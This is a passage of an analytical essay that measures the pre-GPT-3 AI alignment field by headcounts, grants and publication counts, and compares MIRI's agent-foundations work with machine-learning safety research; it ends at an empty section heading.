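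MIRI's research associates, who were not on its staff, also did some of its theoretical work. In its review of 2018, MIRI listed posts by Vanessa Kosoy and Stuart Armstrong alongside those of its own researchers. If Mindermann counted such people, they would be among his 37. Farquhar had already noticed the same kind of problem for 2016, when several key researchers moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI and may have kept working on the same problems there.

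The known cases are too few to correct the shares. Hubinger's case raises the machine-learning share, while Kosoy's and Armstrong's lower it. But in a field of 50 people, each misclassified researcher changes the result by two percentage points.

### Projecting present-day organisations backwards

Stephen McAleese has published two continuous series of headcounts, one in 2022 and the other in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Both estimate the growth of the whole field, so he needed only a rough figure for each year. Neither contains an actual count of staff in 2016 or 2018.

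For both series, McAleese listed organisations that do technical AI safety research, with the year each was founded and an estimate of its staff at the time of writing. He based the 2025 estimates on team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, making what he called an intuitive guess for each. He then had to fill in the earlier years.

In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from its founding. If an organisation founded in year *f* had *N* researchers in 2022, its number in year *t* would be

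N × (t − f) / (2022 − f).

The 2022 list shows 20 safety researchers at DeepMind and a founding year of 2012, so the formula gives 20 × 4/10 = 8 safety staff in 2016, at least twice Farquhar's estimate of 3 to 4. For MIRI, listed with 15 researchers and a founding year of 2000, it gives about 11, but the real number was seven. The formula gives zero staff in 2016 for organisations that opened that year.

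In 2025 he assumed, more simply, that every organisation had always had its present number of researchers. He now dated DeepMind to 2010, so his estimates include 30 safety researchers there in every year since then. They include 15 at OpenAI in 2016, when Farquhar thought that it and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5. They include ten at MIRI in every year from 2000 to 2024, which is too many for 2016 and half the true number for early 2020.

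The organisations that the 2025 table dates to 2016 or earlier add up to 108 FTE for 2016. The 2022 method gives roughly a quarter of that. MIRI's share of the field in 2016 is therefore about 9% by the 2025 method and roughly 40% by the 2022 method. Someone could use the first figure to argue that agent foundations was marginal in 2016, or the second to argue that it was a leading part of the field. The difference comes entirely from assumptions about how organisations grow and from changes to the list of organisations.

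One reader who had been around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI, whereas McAleese's 2025 series put the number at about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and attributed the error to assuming that each organisation's staff had stayed constant. He thought it might be more realistic to start each organisation at one researcher and assume steady growth, though this would be inaccurate for organisations that grew quickly and then levelled off. Another reader noticed that the figures for past years had risen from one series to the next, and suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. McAleese agreed that adding more organisations was one reason.

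The 2025 table's categories are also misleading for earlier years, because each organisation has a single label based on its work in 2025. OpenAI, listed with a founding year of 2016, is under "LLM safety" (large language models). Applied to 2016, that label would put 15 people at OpenAI on LLM safety two years before the company released its first GPT model. CHAI is under "RL safety" (reinforcement learning), and all of MIRI is under "Agent foundations", even for the years when it had a machine-learning agenda.

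So a chart of these categories by year mostly shows when today's organisations opened. It cannot show an organisation changing direction, such as a safety team moving from game-playing agents to language models, which is the kind of change the common story about GPT-3 describes.

Even estimates of the field's present size vary widely. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI* (Hilton, 2023) gives three estimates of the number of technical AI safety researchers: 267 FTE adapted from McAleese's 2022 estimates, 580 using an adapted version of Leech's method, and 196 from the AI Watch database. The highest is about three times the lowest, even though most of the organisations had websites and staff who could be asked. McAleese derived a figure for 2016 from his present-day estimates, so it has this uncertainty as well as uncertainty about growth.

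### The AI Watch database

The obvious remedy is to record when people held each job. Issa Rice began building AI Watch in October 2017 to do roughly this. *Portfolio of Issa Rice* describes the site as tracking the field's people, organisations and technical agendas. Contributors look up old team pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of websites, and check LinkedIn and blog posts. According to the guidance in the AI Watch code repository, they should enter full dates for each position, so in principle the database could give the number of people at each organisation in any year. Anyone can download and reuse the data for free.

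Rice wrote that many start and end dates were missing because they are hard to find, so someone who left an organisation in 2017 but has no end date would still appear to be working there in 2020. The repository includes a check for people who seem to hold two current jobs at one organisation, which often reveals a missing end date, but the check cannot catch someone who just left the organisation. The people Rice had yet to add included former employees, many independent researchers and most interns, and their absence lowers the counts for earlier years.

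The inclusion rules also affect the balance between the two traditions. A few blog posts on AI safety could be enough to get someone listed, and Rice included office managers at safety organisations. For companies trying to build AGI, Rice listed only the safety researchers where they could be identified, and otherwise all staff. A raw count by organisation could therefore make a company's safety team look far larger than it was, while MIRI's total would be too high only by its office staff. Hilton had to estimate each organisation's full-time equivalent by judgement instead of adding up the names, and ended with a 90% interval of 76 to 536 technical researchers.

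## Funding

Several of the field's main funders published the amounts they gave, and one also published its reasons. Their records provide a second estimate of how the field divided its resources and cover the university researchers missing from the 2016 headcounts.

### Spending from 2014 to 2017

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar estimated that organisations spent $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called the 2017 data a very loose guess.

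He tried to count money in the year recipients spent it rather than the year a donor announced it, which matters for grants that last several years. For example, the Future of Life Institute awarded its first grants in July 2015, and he assumed that the recipients would spend nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, since universities take months to release a grant. For companies, he estimated how much time their researchers spent on safety and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing.

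The early figures look about right. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each, and Farquhar put their combined spending in 2014 at $1.75 million.

MIRI accounted for about half of the field's spending in 2014, when it and FHI divided the work roughly evenly. Its share was still about half in 2015, when it spent $1.65 million according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then starting to fund the field. In 2016 MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million, or 27% of Farquhar's total. Its share fell because the field's spending rose by $3.28 million between 2015 and 2016, and MIRI accounted for only about $0.1 million of the increase.

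In early 2017, Farquhar nevertheless described MIRI's technical agenda as "the largest coherent research project". He wanted more senior AI researchers to take up other agendas, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for the sake of diversity. His description is some of the best contemporary support for the common story, at least for 2016. But the largest project need not make up most of the field, and the grants that set off much of the growth in 2016 went to many small projects.

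### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round was the first formal call for research proposals in AI safety. Elon Musk had pledged $10 million to the programme, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to fund more of the strong proposals. About 300 research groups applied. The Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 37 awards, which add up to $6.70 million. The Institute gave the total as $7.1 million in the same report and as $6.5 million on a later page about the programme.

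The table classifies the 37 awards based on their titles and the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

| Subject | Awards | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that learn | 9 | $1.53m | 23% |
| Learning as one part of a wider method | 5 | $0.82m | 12% |
| Other technical work, such as verification and automated reasoning | 7 | $1.18m | 18% |
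| Agent foundations | 2 | $0.29m | 4% |
| Strategy, forecasting, policy and economics | 10 | $2.45m | 37% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45m | 7% |

The nine awards for learning systems include the largest project grant of the round, $342,727 to Stuart Russell for work on value alignment. Two others went to Thomas Dietterich, for work on systems that detect situations their designers never anticipated, and Owain Evans, for work on inferring people's preferences from their often flawed choices.

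The next five awards are harder to classify. Vincent Conitzer's group, for example, planned to use machine learning to find out which features of a situation affect moral judgements, but also drew on philosophy and game theory. The two awards for agent foundations went to Benja Fallenstein at MIRI ($250,000) and to Ramana Kumar, then at Cambridge ($36,750). Kumar proposed to build simple agents that use mathematical proof to decide whether to modify themselves.

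Among the 23 technical awards, work on learning systems received 40% of the money, or 62% if the five doubtful cases are included, and work on agent foundations received under 8%. MIRI's own budget was much larger than its award, so these percentages describe what the Institute's reviewers chose from mostly academic applicants rather than the whole field.

Much less of the round went to prosaic alignment in the strict sense. The closest project, Christiano's, received $50,000, which was less than 1% of the round and a fifth of Fallenstein's award. He proposed to study systems that act as a human operator would have acted if asked, and how people could oversee such systems on problems too complex for people to reason about unaided.

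The only award with deep networks in its title was Fuxin Li's, for $121,642. Open Philanthropy thought deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners and suspected that modest budgets were partly responsible, because the Institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew.

By 2016, spending on machine-learning work was about equal to MIRI's budget. If recipients of these awards spent 37% of their money that year, the nine learning projects spent about $0.57 million, or $0.87 million with the five doubtful ones. Farquhar's estimate of 3.5 to 5.5 full-time researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain implies another $1.05 million to $1.65 million at his assumed cost per researcher. The total is $1.6 million to $2.5 million, against $1.75 million for MIRI, though the company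 figure is probably a little high because most of DeepMind's researchers arrived late in the year. The machine-learning money, however, was spread over three companies and about a dozen universities without a common agenda.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave MIRI less than it could have

Open Philanthropy made potential risks from advanced AI a major priority in 2016. That August it gave $5,555,550 over five years to help Russell open CHAI, which planned to research value alignment, including inverse reinforcement learning from text and video. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety an accepted part of machine learning. It also thought Russell was more focused on these risks than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority.

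Soon afterwards it gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, for work on both of MIRI's agendas, according to MIRI (2016). It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

Open Philanthropy explained the decision at unusual length. MIRI had submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all from agent foundations. Four concerned how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check, and the other how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei reviewed the papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer who published his own assessment of MIRI's research in 2017,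 spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student might produce a comparable set of work in one to three years without supervision. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-reasoning programs was an exception, and its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

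That judgement depends on the same disagreement as Christiano's 2016 essay. Someone who expects deep learning to produce AGI soon will discount agent foundations more heavily than someone who expects a long wait or a different kind of system. The advisers were not neutral, as all four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

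Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for still funding MIRI. It was unsure of its own assessment, since few people were qualified to judge the work, and it credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. It valued having some researchers focus on how standard approaches might fail. It also thought MIRI's new machine-learning agenda might produce better research, though it worried that MIRI had very little hands-on experience in the field. It thought it could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the sum that best signalled its attitude.

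By 2016, a major new donor had examined agent foundations closely and preferred other approaches. People who worked on machine-learning safety were advising the donor on where to give, which suggests that prosaic alignment was not marginal everywhere in the field.

### Grants from 2016 to 2020

The table lists Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI, OpenAI and MIRI over the period. Its AI programme also included fellowships and policy research.

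| Recipient | Date | Amount | Term | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11m |
| MIRI | September 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50m |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 years | $10.00m |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25m |
| MIRI | June 2018 | $150,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33m |
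| CHAI | November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | $0.10m |
| MIRI | April 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85m |

The June 2018 grant was for retraining programmers who wanted to move into AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. Good Ventures is a foundation that helped create Open Philanthropy.

OpenAI received 59% of the $50.5 million in the table, MIRI 29% and CHAI 11%. MIRI received 72% of the money excluding the OpenAI grant. Whether the donor appears to have favoured machine learning or MIRI therefore depends on how much of the OpenAI grant counts as alignment funding.

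Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 mainly because of a very positive review of *Logical Induction*. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. In 2016 it had said that good results from the machine-learning agenda might justify renewal, but a theorem from agent foundations helped persuade it. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had by then funded other groups. On balance its advisers' views still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", and it aimed to pay for about half of MIRI's budget.

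The later grants are weaker evidence of Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research, because a committee set the amounts in 2019 and 2020 by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy said each time that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. With the rest of the 2019 grant, the 2020 grant gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) expected to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, four times MIRI's 2016 budget.

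MIRI announced this money on 27 April 2020, a month before GPT-3, so donors had not abandoned it by then. But the grants were for general support, and MIRI was putting most of its new hiring into research that it kept private, so the grants do not show how much went to agent foundations. CHAI's large increase came in January 2021, when Open Philanthropy renewed its support with nearly $12 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

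### The OpenAI grant

The OpenAI grant averaged $10 million a year over its three years, almost as much as the $10.5 million Farquhar had forecast for the entire field in 2017. He published his forecast in February, before the grant became public. Hoffman wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

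OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support for the whole organisation. Most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefits of the grant to come from the partnership. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

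To see how the grant changes the machine-learning share, start with the rest of the field's machine-learning spending in 2017. A rough figure is $3 million. This includes $1.05 million to $1.65 million for company researchers, if staffing stayed at its level at the end of 2016, and $1.1 million for one year of the CHAI grant. The nine learning projects from 2015 add about $0.5 million. If a fraction f of the OpenAI grant counts as machine-learning-based alignment work, its share of the field's spending is

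(3 + 10f) / (10.5 + 10f).

MIRI's share, assuming it spent about $2 million, is 2 / (10.5 + 10f).

| Part of the grant counted | Field total | Machine-learning share | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.5m | 29% | 19% |
| 10% | $11.5m | 35% | 17% |
| Half | $15.5m | 52% | 13% |
| All | $20.5m | 63% | 10% |

Counting the whole grant is clearly wrong as a measure of research, since it would treat OpenAI's work on making AI more capable as alignment work. But some of it should count, because one of the grant's purposes was to increase safety work at OpenAI and elsewhere. Farquhar thought OpenAI and Google Brain together had at most a few people's worth of safety research at the end of 2016, which suggests a fraction near the bottom of the table, perhaps 10%. Even that double-counts a little, because the $3 million already includes some of those researchers' salaries. Machine learning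 has a larger share than MIRI in every row, but it has a majority only if about half of the grant counts.

Hoffman doubted that the deal was about money. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained Open Philanthropy's backing as a safety organisation, in exchange for a board seat. If he was right, the grant paid for even less research than the estimate in the 10% row.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for the size of its grant to OpenAI are better evidence of its priorities than the amount. It thought AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important in that case. Its advisers had thought MIRI's agenda was least likely to help in the same case. Open Philanthropy's most expensive decision of the period thus reflected a belief that the companies building AI with machine learning might well determine the outcome,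 which is close to the assumption behind prosaic alignment.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, the OpenAI researchers Amodei and Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. One donor's choice may therefore be weak evidence of opinion in the wider field, but the disclosure shows that leading supporters of machine-learning safety work were close to its most important source of money.

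### Money and effort

Spending is a poor measure of how much research people did, because the same researcher costs different amounts in different places. Farquhar thought that a researcher who moved from a lightly funded non-profit post to OpenAI could cost roughly ten times as much in his data. His figure of $300,000 per company researcher was a loose approximation. If company researchers cost twice that, MIRI's share of 2016 spending would fall from 27% to between 21% and 23%, even though the amount of research would be the same.

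The difference was greater for independent researchers. Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, offered them $10,000 a month from a fund of about $120,000, enough to pay one person for a year. The $300,000 that Farquhar assumed for one company researcher would have paid an independent researcher for two and a half years at that rate. MIRI's costs were closer to a company's. Its 2016 budget comes to $250,000 for each of its seven research fellows, though that also covered support staff and MIRI's other work.

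Donations also depend on who has money to give. Timelines Wiki attributes some of the 2017 donations to MIRI to people who had grown rich from that year's rise in cryptocurrency prices. These donors valued MIRI, but they would have given less if prices had fallen, even if their opinion of agent foundations had stayed the same.

The field's own donors also paid for a larger part of MIRI's work than of machine-learning research. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to attract less money from traditional sources than most other research it might support, and saw this as a reason to fund it. Russell, by contrast, already had about $280,000 from the US military's research agency, DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had also applied for a government grant of $7 million to $10 million. Totals that include only donors worried about AI risk would leave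 out most of that money and understate the funding for machine-learning work on alignment.

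## Publications and citations

Most of the large grants to MIRI and OpenAI were for general support, so they are weak evidence of what the recipients studied. Publications are more direct evidence. Three collections cover the field's writing before GPT-3 well enough to support a count. Riedel and Deibel compiled their database from organisations' own publication lists and from earlier reviews and bibliographies. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, used software to group papers and forum posts by subject. Larks, a pseudonymous donor, reviewed the year's research for other donors each December from 2016.

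The three collections overlap. Riedel and Deibel found some of their papers through Larks's reviews, and Kirchner and colleagues started their set of preprints from Riedel and Deibel's database. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent searches.

### Papers from safety organisations

Riedel and Deibel aimed for complete coverage only of work written for formal review, such as conference papers, journal articles and preprints, that 17 safety-focused organisations had produced since 2016. This came to about 360 items, including work on policy and forecasting. They linked a paper to an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding, and they divided credit equally when several organisations qualified.

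They named CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical safety papers. MIRI was not on the list, although it was probably still one of the largest groups by staff. CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI worked largely on systems that learn. FHI is harder to place, because Larks discussed four technical papers by its researchers for 2018, and three were formal theory. Even so, if agent foundations had dominated the field's formal literature, MIRI should have been near the top of the list.

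Organisations published different numbers of papers partly because their researchers had different reasons to publish. Doctoral students at Berkeley needed conference papers to get jobs, while MIRI's staff did not. MIRI also kept most of its research private from late 2018. A ranking of organisations by number of papers therefore reflects their publishing habits as well as how much research they did.

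In 2020, the year of GPT-3, the 17 organisations in the database produced 50 formally written technical papers, down from 73 in 2019, and the number fell at all four of the largest contributors. Papers from outside these organisations rose from 19 to 32, or from 21% to 39% of the total, so the total fell less sharply, from 92 to 82. When Riedel and Deibel included blog posts and other web content, the count rose from 125 in 2019 to 161 in 2020.

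Riedel and Deibel had no convincing explanation for the fall. Most of it was in conference papers, which the pandemic could have reduced, but conference papers on policy and strategy became more common in the same year. Organisations may also have been slow to hear about their own researchers' latest papers. Riedel and Deibel advised readers to trust the 2020 figures even less than the others, so those figures are a poor baseline for measuring GPT-3's effect.

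### What citations measure

Riedel and Deibel also ranked papers by citations for each year from 2016 to 2020, though they warned that this had "massive" drawbacks. They thought citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance.

Citations also skew comparisons between the two research traditions, because they favour machine learning for reasons unrelated to opinion inside the AI risk field. Tens of thousands of academics worked on AI, and any of them might cite a paper on robustness or interpretability. Few people outside the field had a reason to cite a theorem about programs that reason about themselves. Riedel and Deibel advised readers of their ranking to start at the top and skip whatever was not sufficiently devoted to transformative AI. A reader who does this has to decide what counts as alignment research before the ranking means much.

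*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reached a wide audience. At the end of 2017, Larks estimated that about 95 papers had taken up its problems. The same review discussed six papers from MIRI. But Larks did not want to give much credit to papers that made present systems safer without addressing the large problems, and thought such work probably hastened the arrival of unsafe human-level AI. Work could therefore be widely cited while people worried about AI risk thought little of it.

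Riedel and Deibel took their citation counts from Google Scholar, which does not record citations for forum posts, so even an influential post has no count to compare with a conference paper's. Of the 358 web items in the database, 106 were posts from the Alignment Forum, 38 were from the related site LessWrong and 17 were from the Effective Altruism Forum.

Riedel and Deibel's dates for papers can also be misleading. They dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date if a journal later published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* therefore counted as a 2020 paper, although it had been cited since at least 2017.

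Even a citation from another safety researcher may be weak evidence of a paper's influence. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced simple environments for testing whether a learning agent causes side effects, exploits its reward or resists interruption. Larks thought the paper was excellent and hoped such tests would become routine. A year later, Larks found only one paper that both cited it and used its environments.

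### Sorting the literature by its text

People who classify papers by hand may disagree about what each one is about. Kirchner and colleagues tried instead to derive topics from the text itself. They gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, where machine-learning researchers post preprints.

They then ran each title and abstract through SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. SPECTER converts a document into a list of 768 numbers, and documents on similar subjects should get similar lists. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the group used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

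The next step, k-means clustering, treats each list as a point in a space of 768 dimensions. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns every point to the nearest. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The procedure tries to make the total

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

as small as possible, where xᵢ is an article's position and μ(i) is the centre of its cluster. More clusters always allow a smaller total, so somebody has to choose how many to use. Kirchner and colleagues chose five after looking at how quickly the total fell, and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. They named the clusters afterwards, by looking at who had written the articles and which words recurred.

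The table gives the size of each cluster and the combined output of its five most prolific authors. An article that two of the five wrote together counts twice, so the percentages in the last column are upper limits.

| Cluster | Articles | Share | Articles by the five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | 444 (45%) |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% | 165 (25%) |
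| Tool alignment | 593 | 19% | 75 (13%) |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 18% | 163 (29%) |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% | 70 (18%) |

Alignment foundations covers attempts to give the subject a sound formal and conceptual basis. It appears as "agent foundations" in one figure. Agent alignment concerns systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning. Tool alignment concerns systems that turn an input into an output, with large language models as the standard example. Value alignment deals with finding out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it.

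Alignment foundations is the largest cluster, but it has only 35% of the technical articles. The two clusters closest to machine learning, agent alignment and tool alignment, together have 1,160 articles. The value alignment cluster is mixed. Its most frequent authors include Stuart Armstrong of FHI, who mostly wrote theory, but also Christiano and Rohin Shah, a CHAI researcher who worked on learning people's preferences.

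The foundations cluster also had fewer authors than its size suggests. Armstrong wrote 154 of its articles, Garrabrant 95 and Demski 94. The five most prolific authors in tool alignment wrote at most 13% of that cluster's articles. Alignment Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, whereas some arXiv papers had more than 60 authors, so counting articles gives one person's post the same weight as a year's work by a large group.

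The size of the alignment foundations cluster is uncertain. The five clusters add up to 3,201 articles, but the two sources contain only 2,845, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the extra 356. The cluster's true share would be 22% if it contained all the extra articles and 35% if it contained none.

Most Alignment Forum posts fall into the theoretical clusters, which Kirchner and colleagues take to include value alignment and governance, and most arXiv papers fall into the two applied clusters. The collection has three times as many posts as preprints, so theory was bound to look large. The method may also have partly sorted articles by style, because SPECTER was trained on scientific abstracts, and the opening paragraphs of a forum post differ from an abstract whatever the subject.

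### Growth and missing papers

The group charted each cluster's share by year and concluded that the field originated in alignment foundations. This fits Farquhar's account of 2014, when MIRI and FHI did almost all the work, but it does not show that foundations still led in 2019. The cluster totals cannot show whether they did, because the collection runs to March 2022. Output rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. At 400 a year, the 22 months after GPT-3 would account for more than 700 articles, about a quarter of the collection.

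The number of arXiv papers in Kirchner and colleagues' dataset dropped sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. Riedel and Deibel had been puzzled by a similar fall, and the resemblance is expected because the preprints came largely from their database. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to find them. They trained it to distinguish the 707 known alignment papers from 1,679 papers outside the set that those papers cited. Given one paper of each kind, it rated the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time.

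When they applied the classifier to arXiv's artificial intelligence section, the apparent drop in 2020 disappeared and relevant preprints increased as fast as forum posts, so at least some of the drop probably came from incomplete records. But the classifier's threshold admitted 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number, and many of them were surely ordinary AI research that resembled alignment work. Adding them would reduce the share of alignment foundations from 31% to 13% if none of them belonged in that cluster. The motives behind those papers are unknown, so counting them raises the same dispute about relevance and motive that affects the headcounts.

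The group's labels also need careful reading for the years before GPT-3. Tool alignment covers more than language models, even though they became its standard example. Its two most frequent authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks, had worked on making image classifiers and other systems reliable. The most frequent authors in agent alignment are Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, Berkeley roboticists whose papers on teaching robots by demonstration would probably have been written even if no one had been concerned about AI risk. Both clusters cover machine-learning-based work in a broad sense.

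### Larks's reviews and a recount of 2018

Larks wrote the annual reviews to help donors choose between organisations, comparing each one's research with its budget as a securities analyst might compare companies. Unlike Kirchner's software, Larks read the papers and gave an opinion on most of them. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, one reader credited the 2020 edition with evaluating a large fraction of that year's alignment research.

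The early reviews are a poor basis for counting papers, because Larks chose what to cover according to donors' needs. In 2016, Larks thought OpenAI did not need small donations and gave it only a few lines. In 2017, FHI asked to be left out, and CHAI got a short entry because it was not seeking money. DeepMind had no section of its own until 2018, when Larks added several groups and read more widely. Comparing the number of machine-learning papers in successive reviews would therefore exaggerate how much that number grew.

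The 2018 review is the most suitable of the first three for a recount. It covers work from December 2017 onwards and predates the release of GPT-2. The table includes each technical work that Larks discussed under an organisation's heading, but leaves out strategy, forecasting, newsletters, general literature reviews and one paper from an earlier year. A series of connected posts counts as one work. "Theory of learning agents" means formal or conceptual work about systems that learn, such as Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's proof that a person's behaviour alone cannot reveal both their preferences and how rational they are.

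| Subject | Formal papers | Posts and other web content | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that learn | 16 (67%) | 7 (54%) | 23 (62%) |
| Theory of learning agents | 5 (21%) | 2 (15%) | 7 (19%) |
| Agent foundations | 3 (13%) | 4 (31%) | 7 (19%) |
| Total | 24 | 13 | 37 |

The 16 papers on systems that learn came from DeepMind and CHAI (five each), OpenAI and Google Brain (two each), and FHI and the research non-profit Ought (one each). The three on agent foundations came from the Australian National University, Cambridge, and the Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with preventing suffering on a vast scale. None came from MIRI. The Australian paper proposed a modified version of AIXI that maximizes only the rewards it receives while confined, and the other two dealt with decision theory.

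Three of the 16 papers on systems that learn may not meet the test of motive. Two concern adversarial examples, and one is a set of psychology experiments comparing people with game-playing agents. Without these three, systems that learn would still account for 13 of 21 papers, or 62%. Moving all five papers on the theory of learning agents into agent foundations would bring that category to eight papers, half as many as the original 16.

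Far fewer papers fit the strict sense of prosaic alignment. The clearest are two OpenAI papers, one on training a strong system with the help of weaker ones and one on having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also qualifies, as does a joint paper by DeepMind and OpenAI researchers that combined human preferences with demonstrations to train agents on Atari games. These four make up 17% of the formal papers, about the same share as agent foundations. No paper on the list describes an attempt to make a general-purpose language model follow instructions. Ought's paper came closest, with a system that predicted how people would judge political claims and rough numerical estimates after thinking for longer.

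Counts based on another reviewer's selection would differ. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which covers some of the same period, includes little on interpretability, uncertainty estimation or adversarial examples because its author had not been following them. It also favours papers with a conceptual insight over those that mainly improve a measured result. The three neglected subjects all belong to machine learning, so counting the papers in that review would give machine learning a smaller share than it had in the literature.

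Larks's opinions changed in the same direction as the count. For 2016, Larks named five especially valuable papers, three of them on agent foundations, including *Logical Induction*. For 2017, Larks's favourite was probably *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. For 2018, Larks called five of the 24 technical papers excellent. Two were theory papers from FHI, two came from OpenAI and one came from DeepMind. None of the five was about agent foundations.

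Larks did not at first advocate machine-learning safety work. The 2016 review called MIRI's new machine-learning agenda a possible mistake, because other researchers could do that work and few outside MIRI would do agent foundations. Larks also admitted then that MIRI's programme might prove unworkable if general AI could be reached simply by adding more layers to neural networks. Larks at first thought Christiano's approach had little in common with mainstream machine learning, but by the end of 2017 practical papers on imitation learning had made it look more promising.

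### Counting forum posts as papers

Including posts in the recount raises agent foundations' share from 13% to 19%, still well behind work on systems that learn. But Larks discussed only a few of the year's posts, and the result reverses if every post counts as a paper. Seventeen more posts on agent foundations would have put it ahead, provided no posts were added on systems that learn. Garrabrant and Demski have 189 entries between them in Kirchner's foundations cluster, although these cover many years and count their joint work twice.

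Two-thirds of the formal papers in Larks's list are about systems that learn. In Kirchner's collection, alignment foundations and value alignment together have 59% of the technical articles, and the two applied clusters have 41%. The categories do not match exactly and the years differ, but the main reason for the reversal is probably the large number of forum posts in Kirchner's collection.

The choice of whether to count forum posts also affects how productive individual organisations appear. When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to posts on its agent foundations forum. Several of them posed a problem about players in a game who must each model the others, and solved it with a fixed-point theorem. Larks declined to give credit for the posts until the authors had written them up as papers, because outsiders found them very hard to evaluate. By Larks's account,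 2017 was a poor year for MIRI compared with 2016 if only papers counted, but its research might have been accelerating if the posts counted too.

Neither rule is obviously right. Formal publication takes months and rewards subjects that conference reviewers already understand, so counting only papers undercounts the work of people who use a forum to work quickly. But a post can be anything from a new theorem to a page of speculation. Riedel and Deibel noted that a typical post is a smaller unit of research than a typical paper, and left web content out of their main analysis because their coverage of it was haphazard. Counting posts is better for finding where the field's conversation took place, and counting papers is better for measuring how much finished research it produced, though a theorem may have appeared only on a forum.

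### MIRI's unpublished research

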